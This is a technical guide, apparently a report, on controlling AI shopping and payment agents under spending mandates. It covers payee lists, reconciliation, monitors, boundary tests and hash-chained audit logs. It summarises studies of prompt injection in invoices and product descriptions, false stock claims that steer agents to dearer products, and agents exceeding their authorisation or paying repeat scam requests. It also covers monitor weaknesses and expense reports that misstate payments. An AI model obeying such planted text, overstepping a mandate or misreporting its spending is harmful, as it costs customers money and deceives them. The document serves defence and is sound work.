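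The business that collects the money may also differ from the one that sells the ink. On a marketplace, the card payment often goes to the marketplace, which pays the seller later. If the mandate lists only the marketplace, the agent can buy from any seller on it. Similarly, many small shops take cards through an intermediary that serves thousands of businesses, and if the mandate lists only the intermediary, the agent can pay any of them. The mandate should name both the seller and the company that collects the payment.

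### New bank details and name checks

Bank transfers have a different weakness, which is that a fraudster can supply new account details. RUSI gives the hypothetical example of a very small business that lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that directs the agent to new bank details, and the agent pays. The amount is within the limit, and the supplier could be one the business has used for years. A mandate for invoices should therefore treat the account number as part of the payee's identity, so that a familiar supplier with a new account counts as a new payee.

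Name-checking services catch some of these payments. Under the UK's Confirmation of Payee, the payer's bank sends the payee's name and account details to the receiving bank before a transfer. The receiving bank replies that the name matches, nearly matches or doesn't match, or that it can't check. The payer can usually continue after a warning. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar service, Verification of Payee, since October 2025.

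The check compares a name with an account, so its reliability depends on the source of the name. If the agent copies both from a forged invoice, and the fraudster has an account in that name, they will match. The name should therefore come from the office's own supplier records. Even then, a match doesn't show that the office owes the money. The service also doesn't cover card payments, so it wouldn't help the ink customer.

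When two payee names nearly match, such as "Smith Cleaning" and "Smith Cleaning Services Ltd", they may belong to the same company, but a language model biased towards completing the payment shouldn't decide whether they do. The provider's software should hold the payment until somebody at the office confirms the new details, using a phone number the office already had, because the number on the invoice may belong to a fraudster.

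### A list, a category or a rule

The customer can restrict payees by name, by type of shop or by a rule such as "shops I've bought from before".

| Term | How software resolves it | Who maintains it | When a new payee needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Looks for the payee on the list | The customer chooses the shops; the provider records their identifiers | Always |
| Category | Reads the shop's category code when the agent pays | The companies that assign the codes | Never, if the code fits |
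| "Bought from before" | Searches past orders, either once or before each payment | Whoever keeps the order history | Always, if software searches once; otherwise only until the first purchase |

Limiting a mandate by category is convenient for someone who expects to use unfamiliar merchants, such as a business traveller who needs restaurants. It works poorly for buying ink, because the category code describes the merchant's main business. A supermarket that sells cartridges usually has a grocery code, so a mandate limited to stationers would block its ink but allow a fountain pen from a stationer. It would also allow purchases from a fraudulent shop with the right code. AP2 has no built-in constraint for categories, so many verifiers would refuse one defined by a provider.

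The rule about past purchases needs a reliable history. If the agent's software searches the customer's inbox for order confirmations, a fraudster can add a shop to that history by sending a fake confirmation. Completed card payments are better evidence. The ink customer's list is fixed, so the software needs to search the history only once. But if every listed shop runs out, the customer may want to allow a single purchase at Shop E.

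*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) has a useful format for such exceptions. Each exception records who approved it and why, and expires after a set period. An exception for Shop E could allow one purchase this week. If a listed shop returns with a new merchant identifier, the provider can accept it without asking the customer, provided the shop signs with the key already on record. Otherwise the provider should ask the customer, because the shop may have changed its payment company or someone may be impersonating it.

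### Why purpose is harder than payee

A card payment message shows the amount, the time and the shop, but seldom what the customer bought and almost never why. Some business card payments include item details, but household purchases rarely do. In AP2's standard flow, only the shop checks the basket against the mandate, even though it profits from sales that break the mandate.

An honest shop's software will refuse an order outside the list, but a dishonest shop's may not. The agent provider should therefore also check the order against the list, in ordinary code, before anything is signed with the agent key.

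Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) treats a product's name, brand, colour and size as context, not as terms that software enforces. Neither it nor AP2 has a field that proves the customer needs ink, so verifiers have to rely on proxies, meaning evidence that usually accompanies the right purpose.

Two cases show how much these proxies differ. In one, Shop A sells the agent a $57 cartridge that doesn't fit the printer. In the other, the shop sells the right cartridge for $31 but signs the customer up for monthly deliveries. The table lists the proxies from strongest to weakest.

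| Evidence of purpose | Wrong cartridge | Right cartridge with a subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Exact items in a signed checkout | Refused | Refused if the subscription is a separate item; otherwise passes |
| Invoice that matches a purchase order | Refused if the order named the right cartridge | First payment passes; later invoices match no order |
| Category code | Passes | Passes |
| Written reason judged by a model | May pass if the model doesn't know what fits | Refused if the model reads and understands the terms |

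Under AP2's exact-item rule, an order would fail if the shop added a monthly delivery plan as a separate line. But a shop can put the plan in its terms of sale and keep the same product number, and the basket will still pass. The best protection against that is a payment credential that works for only one charge. The shop then can't collect the next month's payment, although it may still claim that the customer owes it.

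Offices often compare an invoice with the purchase order and a record of what arrived. This catches a shop that bills for the right printer cartridge but ships a different one, which a signed checkout can't detect. The comparison depends on someone other than the paying agent writing the order. If the agent writes it and wrongly believes the office still has its old printer, it will order the wrong cartridge, and the order, invoice and delivery record will all agree.

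The written reason is the weakest proxy because the agent supplies it. An agent misled by a false product description will explain, perhaps persuasively, that the customer needs this cartridge. A model can still find problems that the stronger proxies miss, such as a subscription in the terms.

### When a product description chooses the purchase

These checks matter more if shops can influence the agent's choice through the text they publish. Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested this by asking an AP2-style shopping agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten normal trials, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. After they added an instruction to one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six of them, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request.

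Debi and colleagues tested only one request and one model, on AP2 version 0.1. They measured rankings rather than purchases and didn't test a defence, and the user still had to approve the basket in that workflow. But the signatures gave no protection against the manipulation, and Aviv and colleagues reached the same conclusion about version 0.2.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger test on the unmodified sample code for version 0.2. All the attacks used text that a dishonest merchant controlled. One made the agent look up another user's payment methods in 90% of 50 trials, and another made it build a basket that differed from the shop's listing in 56% of 50 trials. A third used a false claim about stock or about which product had replaced which, and moved the agent to a more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 trials on a newer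 Gemini model.

These rates are closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve than to what an average dishonest shop would, because the researchers improved the wording over three rounds. The first two attacks began at 32% and 14%.

The false claim is probably the most worrying of the three for an ink customer. It contains no instruction, so training a model to ignore instructions in product text doesn't guard against it. Honest shops also often make claims about stock. The attack worked between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time on 17 Google models, and 41.1% on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which predates GPT-6 Astra. It worked only 1.2% of the time on Claude Opus 5, which declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand, checked with the shop or suggested a third product.

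A model can learn to resist, but the customer usually doesn't choose the model, and Louck and colleagues found that neither price nor general ability predicted which models would resist. A filter in the wrong place didn't help either. Google's consumer assistant rejected a false claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but followed the same claim in all 12 trials when it fetched the sentence from a web page, which is how shop listings reach an agent.

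### Keeping shop text away from the decision

*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) describes two common types of defence. Content scanning looks for suspicious wording and removes or blocks it. Provenance tracking records where text came from, whatever its wording, so that software can stop untrusted text from triggering a sensitive action such as a payment.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) tracks the source of each value the agent passes to a tool. A product page could then supply the cartridge's description but not the payee. A misled agent could still choose the wrong tool and pass it trusted values, for example by calling a "subscribe" tool with an approved shop and the customer's own card.

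*ROPE* (2026) makes the permitted sources depend on the task, and checks each proposed action without requiring the agent to follow a fixed plan. In the invoice example, the amount could come from the supplier's invoice, but the account number could come only from the office's verified records, so the hidden text would not affect where the money goes.

An agent that chooses between cartridges has a harder problem because it has to read the shops' descriptions. Louck and colleagues therefore let the agent read freely, and their software checks the result. The software records each listing when the agent sees it, then rejects a basket that contains an unlisted item, a changed price, too large a quantity or a total that doesn't add up. It also rejects any payee other than the merchant that displayed the product. Tax, delivery and discounts pass if they appear as separate lines that the shop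 displayed or the customer authorised.

They also applied AP2's own payee and amount checks to recorded attacks from 27 models.

| What the shop's text achieved | Recorded cases | What the checks did |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the payment to someone else | 634 | A list of allowed payees rejected all of them |
| Raised the price at checkout from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A limit set at the requested price rejected all of them |
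| Added an item without raising the total | 597 | The price limit passed all of them; comparison with the listing catches the extra item |

A simple list of payees therefore provides a lot of protection, if someone fills it in. According to its documentation, AP2 relies on constraints to limit the damage from a misled agent. But one of its two sample shopping agents, the one for customers who are present, creates mandates with no constraints, and AP2's software treats an empty list as having no violations.

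None of the structural checks stopped the false stock claims. In 68 successful attacks, the agent had bought a real product at its displayed price, so the basket contained nothing for the checks to reject. The researchers propose asking the customer whenever the agent picks a product more expensive than the cheapest one that meets the request. That rule would have prompted a question in all 68 cases, but it would also have interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases in which the more expensive product was the right one.

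The other eight legitimate purchases went through without a question because the customer had stated a budget, which the rule treats as permission to spend up to that amount. Louck and colleagues conclude that a budget removes unnecessary questions without weakening the protection. That doesn't seem right for the ink mandate, because its $60 limit would count as permission. A shop that falsely claimed the $31 cartridge was out of stock could then move the agent to the $54 one without anyone asking the customer.

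The budget limits the customer's total overpayment to at most $69, because the agent can buy only three cartridges at $54 before it runs short of money. Lowering the $60 limit to $35 would prevent any overpayment, but it would leave the printer empty when the compatible cartridge really is out of stock. It would be better to keep the $60 limit and add a rule that the agent must ask before paying, say, $10 more than the price of the cheapest cartridge on the customer's list.

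The provider's software can also test the claim without asking a person, by requesting a signed checkout for the $31 cartridge. A shop that signs one commits to supplying the cartridge.

It is still unclear how much these defences reduce the number of purchases an agent completes. The structural checks rejected no legitimate baskets in the tests, but the researchers counted extra questions rather than tasks the agent failed to finish. They also haven't yet tested live whether AP2's sample agent for absent customers resists the false stock claims. That agent does set a payee list and an amount limit. For comparison, they cite CaMeL, a more general defence that separates the part of an agent that reads untrusted text from the part that can act. CaMeL lowers an agent's usefulness by several percentage points.

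### What a model can decide about purpose

Fixed rules can't detect that an "ink care plan" is a subscription, or that the shop's returns page excludes opened cartridges. Supporters of model-based checks want a second model to compare each purchase with the customer's request before the agent pays. Opponents argue that the second model can make the same mistakes as the agent, and that a dishonest shop can write text to deceive both.

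Louck and colleagues provide some evidence for the objection. They tried software that measures how close a basket is in meaning to the request. It worked poorly when the request named a type of product, as "keep the printer in ink" does, because no particular product was a close match. A threshold strict enough to catch attacks also rejected many legitimate baskets. Their separate scanner for suspicious text wrongly flagged 12% of harmless cases in a demanding test. Attackers who could see its results and try again got 79% of their instructions to change the basket past it.

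Those tools used small models and lists of keywords, so a large language model could well do better. But large models are inconsistent too. On one page, the premium version of Google's assistant identified the false claim as an attack in one trial but followed it in 11 of the other 12. Claude Opus 5's results suggest that a much more reliable judge is possible, although the researchers tested it as a shopper, not as a judge of another agent's purchases.

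The agent provider could afford to run a model check on every request, even if a card network wouldn't. The researchers argue that this would be too expensive for a payment gateway, but by their own figures, one such system, Task Shield, costs about a dollar per thousand requests. That is about a tenth of a cent per request, which is trivial next to the price of a $31 cartridge.

Fixed rules should decide whether a payment may go ahead, and the model should only be able to object. The rules can check that the payee is on the list, the product numbers match and the amount is within the limit. The model can then read the terms of sale and hold a purchase that seems to include a subscription, but it can't approve a shop or product that the rules refused. If an attacker fools the model, the customer is no worse off than without it. Only the customer should be able to approve a new shop or a cartridge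 outside the list.

A model that cannot approve purchases can still cause trouble by objecting too often. If it wrongly stopped 12% of purchases, the ink customer would expect about one unnecessary question over the five orders the mandate allows. An office that pays 500 invoices a month would get 60 a month, and its staff would soon approve them without reading. The office would do better to check each invoice against its order and a verified account number, and use the model only for invoices with unusual terms.

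## Detecting actions outside the mandate

Checks before payment won't stop every bad payment, so somebody also has to look for the ones that got through. The method depends on the kind of failure, because each kind leaves different evidence.

| Failure | Evidence | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Limit breach | The mandate, the ledger and the final charge | Deterministic checks, before payment and again afterwards |
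| Bypass | Bank and card statements | Reconciliation with the mandates that verifiers accepted |
| Unintended payment within limits | The original request, past purchases and the customer's reaction | A model's judgement, or a question to the customer |

Breaches of a spending limit are the easiest to find. The code that refuses a $75 cartridge before payment can also check the final charge, in case a $58 quote turned into a $62 charge. Exact rules can also avoid false alarms. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) tested a deterministic monitor on four AI assistants, and the monitor flagged none of the harmless conversations. A cruder baseline, which searched for forbidden categories of information, flagged at least 98% of the harmless conversations with a finance assistant, because customers had good reason to mention such information.

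The $57 cartridge for the old printer is much harder to detect. It passes every check, and past purchases are misleading because the customer bought that cartridge for years. The best evidence comes after the purchase, when the customer may return the cartridge, or the agent may order more black ink within a week even though the first cartridge should have lasted for months. The provider can learn of the mistake sooner by sending a short message after each purchase, with a button for "this is wrong".

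### Reconciling the ink statement

Reconciliation means comparing what the customer's accounts paid with what verifiers accepted. It needs records from more than one company. As PYMNTS reported, a bank may not see what the shopper authorised, while a credential provider doesn't see charges to a card that a shop has stored. Suppose the customer's July card statement has three charges for ink:

| Date | Shop | Amount |
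|---|---|---|
| July 7 | Shop A | $54 |
| July 9 | Shop A | $54 |
| July 21 | Shop B | $31 |

The credential provider accepted only one closed mandate in July, for a $54 order at Shop A on July 6. The reconciliation has seven steps:

1. Collect the statement, the accepted mandates with their receipts, and the order histories from the shops.
2. Remove pending holds, and group any charges that belong to one order shipped in parts.
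3. Match each charge to a mandate by payment reference, or by shop, amount and date if the statement has no reference. The July 7 charge matches.
4. Mark that mandate as used, so that the July 9 charge can't match it as well.
5. Find out why the remaining charges have no mandate. Shop A's history contains only one order, so the July 9 charge is a duplicate. Shop B's history contains an order paid for with a stored card, which suggests a bypass.
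6. Look for accepted mandates without a charge. There are none here, but one could mean that a payment is still pending or that the shop charged another account.
7. Correct the ledger. It recorded $54, but the three charges come to $139, so the agent has $61 left instead of $146 until somebody resolves the other two.

The agent's own summary of its spending can't replace these records. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) compared agents' expense reports with their actual payments. Of 175 failed runs, ten failed mainly because the report was wrong.

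Two charges of $54 could also be for two cartridges. A duplicate charge and a repeat purchase can have the same amount, seller and timing, so *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tells them apart with an identifier that stays the same for every attempt at one purchase. AP2's checkout hash can also distinguish them, because a second cartridge would have its own signed checkout.

The Shop B charge may also be legitimate, since the customer could have bought that cartridge in person. The provider has to ask the customer, unless the agent has a card that nobody else uses, in which case any charge without a mandate is immediately suspicious. Daily reconciliation is better than monthly, because the agent can keep spending between checks and some legal deadlines for reporting a payment are short.

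### Patterns that no single payment reveals

A monitor can catch split orders by adding up payments to one shop over a period such as two days and comparing the total with the limit for a single payment. This will also flag two honest orders on consecutive days if their total exceeds the limit, so a flag should lead to a question rather than a refusal.

A monitor that compares each payment only with the previous one can easily miss gradual changes. Suppose the agent pays $31, $36, $42 and $49 for the same cartridge. No increase exceeds 17%, so a monitor that tolerates increases of up to 20% never raises an alert, although the price has risen by 58%. The monitor should compare each price with the price on the day of approval and with the shop's advertised price. Srivastava and Paul note that a seller can slowly shift a baseline built from past payments, but can change the advertised price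 only by changing it for every buyer. If the mandate allows a whole category of shops, the agent may also gradually start buying from different ones. To detect this, the monitor can track the share of spending at shops that the agent didn't use in the first month.

Repeated attempts just below a limit may mean that a seller or a misled agent has learned where the limit is. If the agent tries to pay $75, $66 and $61 before succeeding at $60, the ledger shows only the $60 purchase, which looks ordinary, so the monitor needs records of refused attempts as well as payments.

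The detectors that Srivastava and Paul tested caught 89% of the cases with gradually rising payments, 53% of those with split payments, and none of those in which the agent spread payments across several payees. There were about 30 cases of each type, so these figures could be off by up to 19 percentage points.

*RATION* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps running totals across an agent's actions. It blocks any action that would break an explicit limit. If an action would only exceed a threshold for normal behaviour, the monitor pauses the agent, prompts it to reconsider and then raises the threshold by half. Raising the threshold avoids repeated interruptions but is risky for payments, because an agent could turn a threshold of four orders a week into six and then nine by persisting. Only the customer should be able to raise such a threshold.

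### Fraud signals that stop working

Banks look for fraud partly by looking for behaviour that is unusual for a person. Much of that behaviour is normal for software.

| Signal in human fraud | Why it fails for an agent | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A purchase at 3 a.m. | The agent may buy whenever the ink runs low | Whether anything triggered the purchase |
| Many payments within an hour | An office agent may pay all its invoices together | Whether each payment has an invoice |
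| An unfamiliar device or location | The agent runs on the provider's servers | Whether the expected agent key signed the request |
| Unusual typing or mouse movements | The agent may use neither | Changes in how the agent searches and compares |

Mavračić's example rules for a retail bank's payment agent include several of the old signals. The rules flag more than three payments in an hour and refer a payment to a person for review if the location doesn't match or the device isn't trusted enough. An office agent with 40 invoices to pay would trigger the first rule within minutes. If the bank compares the customer's usual location with that of the provider's data centre, every payment could trigger the location rule.

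Identity checks also become less informative, because an agent that has been hijacked or has misunderstood the customer still has the right credentials. Signals about the payee remain useful, because a newly opened account or a copycat website is just as suspicious when software is paying.

*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) presents a monitor for agents' payments that still relies on purchases at night and the time since the last payment. Those signals worked partly because the training data imitated human cardholders, with simulated agents added afterwards, and fraud in that data rose late at night. A monitor trained on agents' own payments might not find that pattern.

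### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, each in several configurations, on 286 simulated tasks based on 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. Some of the tasks involved shopping and finance. The agents took actions the user hadn't authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was almost the same (19.1%) in runs where the agent completed the task, so a successful purchase is weak evidence that the agent stayed within its authority.

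Ordinary pressures caused more overstepping than malicious instructions did in matched tasks (23.5% vs. 17.6%), so a monitor that looks only for prompt injection would miss many cases. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest, although this doesn't prove that asking reduced overstepping.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates with 648 synthetic tasks. The models that completed the most tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Every task offered the agent a tempting but unauthorised shortcut, so these figures don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. In 86% of the tasks, at least one run finished the job without overstepping, so the shortcuts were rarely necessary.

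Chen and colleagues' benchmark is the closest test to the ink mandate. In it, 12 models used real digital currency to buy data from simulated sellers. When a seller asked for a second payment for data already bought, the models paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Three models, including GPT-6 Astra, passed 79 of the 80 payment tasks and made no payment or budget errors. Each model attempted each task only once, and the company behind the benchmark also sells access to the models it tested.

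### How well monitors perform

Some monitors use statistics, while others have a language model judge whether an action fits what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language-model monitor for a coding agent. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises other people's stress test of that monitor. *StepShield* (2026) compares a language-model judge with fixed rules for detecting misbehaving agents.

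| Source and monitor | Test data | Bad actions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ogunsusi: statistical model and rules | Synthetic card payments with simulated agents | 100% of scope violations; 72% of attacks through hijacked agents | 1.03% |
| Srivastava and Paul: statistical checks | Synthetic payments modelled on real ones | Better than chance on 12 of 20 types | 6.5% |
| Anthropic: language model | Real coding actions | 83% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
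| besthub.dev: the same monitor | Deliberately ambiguous coding tasks | 19% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
| *StepShield*: language model | Agent runs, 8.1% of them bad | 95.4% | 5.6% |
| *StepShield*: fixed rules, as a baseline | The same runs | 86% | 78% |

Ogunsusi reports a perfect score on scope violations, but the simulation labels each agent's permitted scope, so a rule only has to check the label. Detecting the hijacked agents is a better test. On a measure that penalises both missed fraud and false alarms, the baseline using ordinary transaction data scored 52%. Adding the customer's past behaviour raised the score to 67%, and adding data about the agent raised it only slightly further, to 69%.

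Srivastava and Paul made their test harder by letting honest prices vary, as real prices do. Their detectors then caught only 3% of sellers who charged more than their listed price.

Anthropic's monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages the agent has read, since either could mislead the monitor. The same design would suit payments. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Results are much worse in the stress test because it puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side. An agent buying ink faces the same difficulty when two cartridges' product numbers differ by one digit.

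*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) checks for this weakness using pairs of cases that differ only in what the user has allowed. In one part of the test, three models judged both cases correctly in 4, 20 and 23 of 24 pairs. A provider could test its own monitor with a $54 order under two mandates, one with a $60 limit and one with a $40 limit.

A monitor also has to be connected to something that can stop the agent. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) tested a food-ordering agent in commercial use on generated conversations. Human reviewers found 23 defects in 100 conversations, but the automatic check marked none of the conversations as failed. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check wrote 125 notes about possible bugs, but the pass-or-fail decision didn't use its notes or scores.

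### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 500 are unintended. Its monitor catches 90% of the unintended payments and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Intended | 9,995 | 989,505 | 999,500 |
| Total | 10,445 | 989,555 | 1,000,000 |

Only 450 of the 10,445 alerts, or 4.3%, are correct. Intended payments outnumber unintended ones by about 2,000 to one, so even a small error rate on intended payments makes most of the alerts false.

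If the provider blocks every flagged payment, it refuses 22 good payments for each bad one it stops. That could make sense for a large, irreversible transfer to a new account, but not for a $31 cartridge.

Delaying flagged payments gives a person time to review them. If each review costs $1, the provider would spend about $23 for each unintended payment it finds, which is reasonable if each mistake costs $57. Srivastava and Paul found a median payment of $0.007 on the service they studied, and a $1 review would cost 143 times that amount. For payments that small, a person can review the agent's record as a whole but not each purchase.

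Asking the customer is the least disruptive option for household purchases. Over five ink purchases, about one customer in twenty would get a question. But 22 out of 23 questions would be about a payment the customer wanted, and that pattern encourages people to approve without thinking. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of its coding agent's permission requests. If customers wrongly approved half of the unintended payments they were asked about, asking would stop 225 of them instead of 450.

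The monitor in this example may also be better than a real one. Srivastava and Paul's detectors caught only 26% of attacks when set to flag about 1% of clean traffic. In *StepShield*, about 60% of the language-model judge's alerts were correct when 8.1% of runs were bad. With 500 bad payments in a million, fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates. False-alarm rates also vary with the material being checked. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that one detector of prompt injection flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 66.9% of harmless tool outputs in a test for agents. A provider should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on its own payments.

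The provider can get better alerts by using the monitor only on risky payments. Suppose 10,000 of the million payments are first orders for a new product, and these include 200 of the 500 unintended ones. If the monitor checked only first orders, it would catch 180 unintended payments and wrongly flag 98 others, so about 65% of its alerts would be right. It would miss the 300 unintended payments that weren't first orders, so the provider would still need customers' replies to the messages it sends after each purchase.

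A second check can also remove false alarms. Anthropic's monitor starts with a fast filter that wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, then examines the flagged actions more carefully. The second check reduces false alarms to 0.4% but raises the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17%.

### Testing before release

Each constraint needs at least one test just inside the limit and one just outside it. For the ink mandate, with $162 already spent in the budget test, these could be:

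| Constraint | Must pass | Must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per payment | $60.00 | $60.01 |
| Budget | $38.00 | $38.01 |
| Number of purchases | The fifth | The sixth |
| Shop | Shop A, signing with the key on record | A shop of the same name with another key |
| Product | One BK-410 cartridge | The same cartridge with a delivery plan |
| Expiry | The last second of November 30 | The first second of December 1 |

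The provider should also send competing requests. If $38 is left, two simultaneous requests for $30 should produce exactly one reservation, however the tester varies the timing. The tester can also cut the connection after the reservation or send the same order twice.

Tests can pass even when a control is missing. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a defect in its own spending-limit software that operators couldn't have detected from outside. Asking which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement code would have exposed the defect. A provider can try this by switching off the $60 check on a test copy and confirming that the $60.01 test fails.

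Tests should also record attempts separately from results. *APort Vault* (2026) counts payment requests, policy decisions, successful payments and payments to forbidden recipients separately. If an agent tries to pay $75 ten times and the verifier refuses each time, no money moves, but the agent isn't ready for release.

Boundary tests work well for deterministic code because it should give the same answer each time. A language model may not, so the provider needs many trials to estimate how often it fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is:

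> (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A clean run of 300 tests rules out failure rates much above 1% at 95% confidence, but not a rate just under 1%, which could still mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million payments. The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of clean tests, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests.

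Chen and colleagues' benchmark recorded no successful scams in 127 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, but by the same shortcut, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. This estimate assumes the attempts were independent. A provider would learn much less from 300 slightly reworded versions of one request than from 300 different purchases. The result also applies only to the version tested and to similar situations, so the provider has to repeat the tests when it changes the model.

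### Responding to a failure

The first step is to stop the agent from starting more purchases. If it has clearly exceeded a limit, stopping it everywhere is justified, since the control that failed may fail again. For a single duplicate charge, it may be enough to suspend purchases at Shop A until the shop explains what happened. The provider can also stop an agent automatically if it keeps attempting forbidden actions. Anthropic stops its coding agent and calls in a person after the agent has been refused three times in a row or 20 times in total. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework that includes controls for banking agents, blocks new payments if the system loses a required control or its record of actions.

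The provider should then revoke the mandate at every company that checks it. Revocation doesn't stop a bypass, so the customer also has to remove the stored card from the account at Shop B, and the provider has to end the agent's access to that account.

How the customer recovers the money depends on what went wrong. Shop A should refund the duplicate $54, and if it refuses, the customer can dispute the charge with the card issuer. The customer may decide to keep the $31 cartridge from Shop B. If the agent has paid a fraudster by bank transfer, someone should call the bank immediately, before the fraudster moves the money.

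A UK customer whose bank treats the payment as authorised has one other possible route to a refund. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse many consumers, charities and very small businesses that fraudsters trick into making transfers. But RUSI points out that the rules define this fraud as deceiving "a consumer" and don't specify what happens when the fraudster deceives only the software.

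The provider should tell the customer which payments went wrong, how much money is missing, whether the agent can still spend and what the customer needs to do. It should also inform the bank or card issuer. If a deceptive product page caused the failure, the provider should check the account of every customer whose agent read that page, since the same text may have caused other failures.

Finally, the provider has to fix the cause, which may not be in the mandate. The $57 cartridge requires a new mandate that names the printer and limits spending to the remaining budget. The duplicate charge needs a fix to the shop's billing or the agent's retry code, and changing the customer's limits wouldn't help. The provider should also turn each failure into a release test, and the agent shouldn't start buying again until it passes that test.

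## Recording the mandate and what was done under it

Suppose the customer complains in October about a cartridge the agent bought in July. By then the provider may have replaced the model, the shop may have rewritten the product page, and the customer probably won't remember the approval screen. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, a law-firm note from October 2026, says there will probably be enough records in such cases, but that it will be difficult to authenticate them, preserve them, link them to one transaction and produce them in a dispute.

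### What belongs in the record

| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| The customer's own words | Whether the agent turned "no more than $60" into $80 |
| The agent's questions and the customer's answers | Whether the agent asked which printer the customer owned |
| The exact text of the approval screen | Whether the customer could see that the mandate allowed compatible cartridges |
| The signed mandate and its version | Which limits applied on the day of the purchase |
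| Each action the agent proposed | What the agent tried to do, even if nothing came of it |
| The rule that allowed or refused the action | Whether the checks worked as the customer expected |
| Software and model versions | Whether a fault began with an update |
| Step-up approvals | Whether the customer agreed to an exception, and at what price |
| Receipts | Whether the shop and its payment processor accepted the order |
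| Refunds and revocations | What the shop has paid back, and whether the agent paid after the customer cancelled |

AP2 creates the signed mandates and receipts but doesn't cover the conversation in which the agent drafted the terms, so the provider has to save that conversation itself. The Goodwin note on Mondaq warns that a voice prompt or a ticked box isn't enough, because the record has to show what the customer reviewed, when, and under what conditions. For the ink mandate, a copy of the approval screen would do this if it included the names of the four shops and the terms the agent had suggested.

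Refunds need their own entries too. An AP2 receipt records only success or error, and a Payment Receipt doesn't contain the amount. If Shop A quotes $58, charges $62 and later returns $4, the receipt doesn't change. The provider has to get the final charge and the refund from the card statement.

Version numbers could matter in court. A New York enforcement attorney told a banking event in November that terms of service might not fully protect an agent's maker from lawsuits, and mentioned product liability as one possible claim (Hill, 2026, *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*). A customer who argues that the software was defective will need to know which version made the purchase.

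In *Mandate Evidence Specification v1* (2026), a draft format for records of this kind, a revocation invalidates only purchases made after its recorded time, with no allowance for clocks that disagree. The log should therefore record when the customer pressed "cancel" and when each verifier learned of it. For purchases, the draft also requires each revocation record to be signed, because an attacker could otherwise disable a working mandate by inserting a false record.

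### A refused purchase and an allowed one

On July 6, the agent tries to buy the $54 cartridge with express delivery, which brings the total to $75. The provider's software blocks the purchase. The agent then orders the same cartridge with free standard delivery.

```text
entry      41
time       2026-07-06 09:12:07 UTC
customer   c-7f3a
mandate    ink, version 1
attempt    order-a
proposed   Shop A, one BK-410, express delivery, $75.00
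checks     shop PASS, product PASS, card PASS,
           amount FAIL (7500 is more than 6000)
decision   REFUSED: amount over limit
approval   not requested
ledger     spent $0, reserved $0
versions   checker 3.2, model M-5
signed     nothing
previous   hash of entry 40
```

```text
entry      42
time       2026-07-06 09:12:31 UTC
customer   c-7f3a
mandate    ink, version 1
attempt    order-b
proposed   Shop A, one BK-410, standard delivery, $54.00
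checks     shop PASS, product PASS, card PASS, amount PASS,
           budget PASS (5400 of 20000), count PASS (1 of 5)
decision   ALLOWED: all constraints met
approval   not needed
ledger     spent $0, reserved $54
versions   checker 3.2, model M-5
signed     closed Checkout Mandate, closed Payment Mandate
previous   hash of entry 41
```

The receipts arrive a few seconds later, and the software records them in new entries because it never edits old ones. The attempt identifier stays the same if the agent retries.

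The record of the refusal is worth keeping even though no money moved. If the customer complains that the ink took five days to arrive, entry 41 shows why, and the customer may decide to exclude delivery from the $60 limit. The record is also evidence that the limit worked, and a monitor needs it to detect probing.

Only the agent provider's log records this refusal. A shop or credential provider would have returned a receipt for a refusal, but the agent provider's software stopped this order before anyone signed a closed mandate.

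A customer may also decide afterwards that a refused action was fine. Racioppi's Mandato then adds a signed approval as a new record and leaves the original refusal in place.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

An ordinary database is weak evidence against the company that runs it, because the company can edit it. A hash chain makes edits detectable:

1. The software calculates a hash from the first entry and a fixed starting value, and stores it with the entry.
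2. It calculates the second hash from the second entry and the first hash.
3. It continues in the same way, so each hash depends on every earlier entry.
4. An auditor recalculates all the hashes from the beginning and compares them with the stored ones.

In symbols, with *r* for an entry, *h* for its hash and ‖ for joining two pieces of data:

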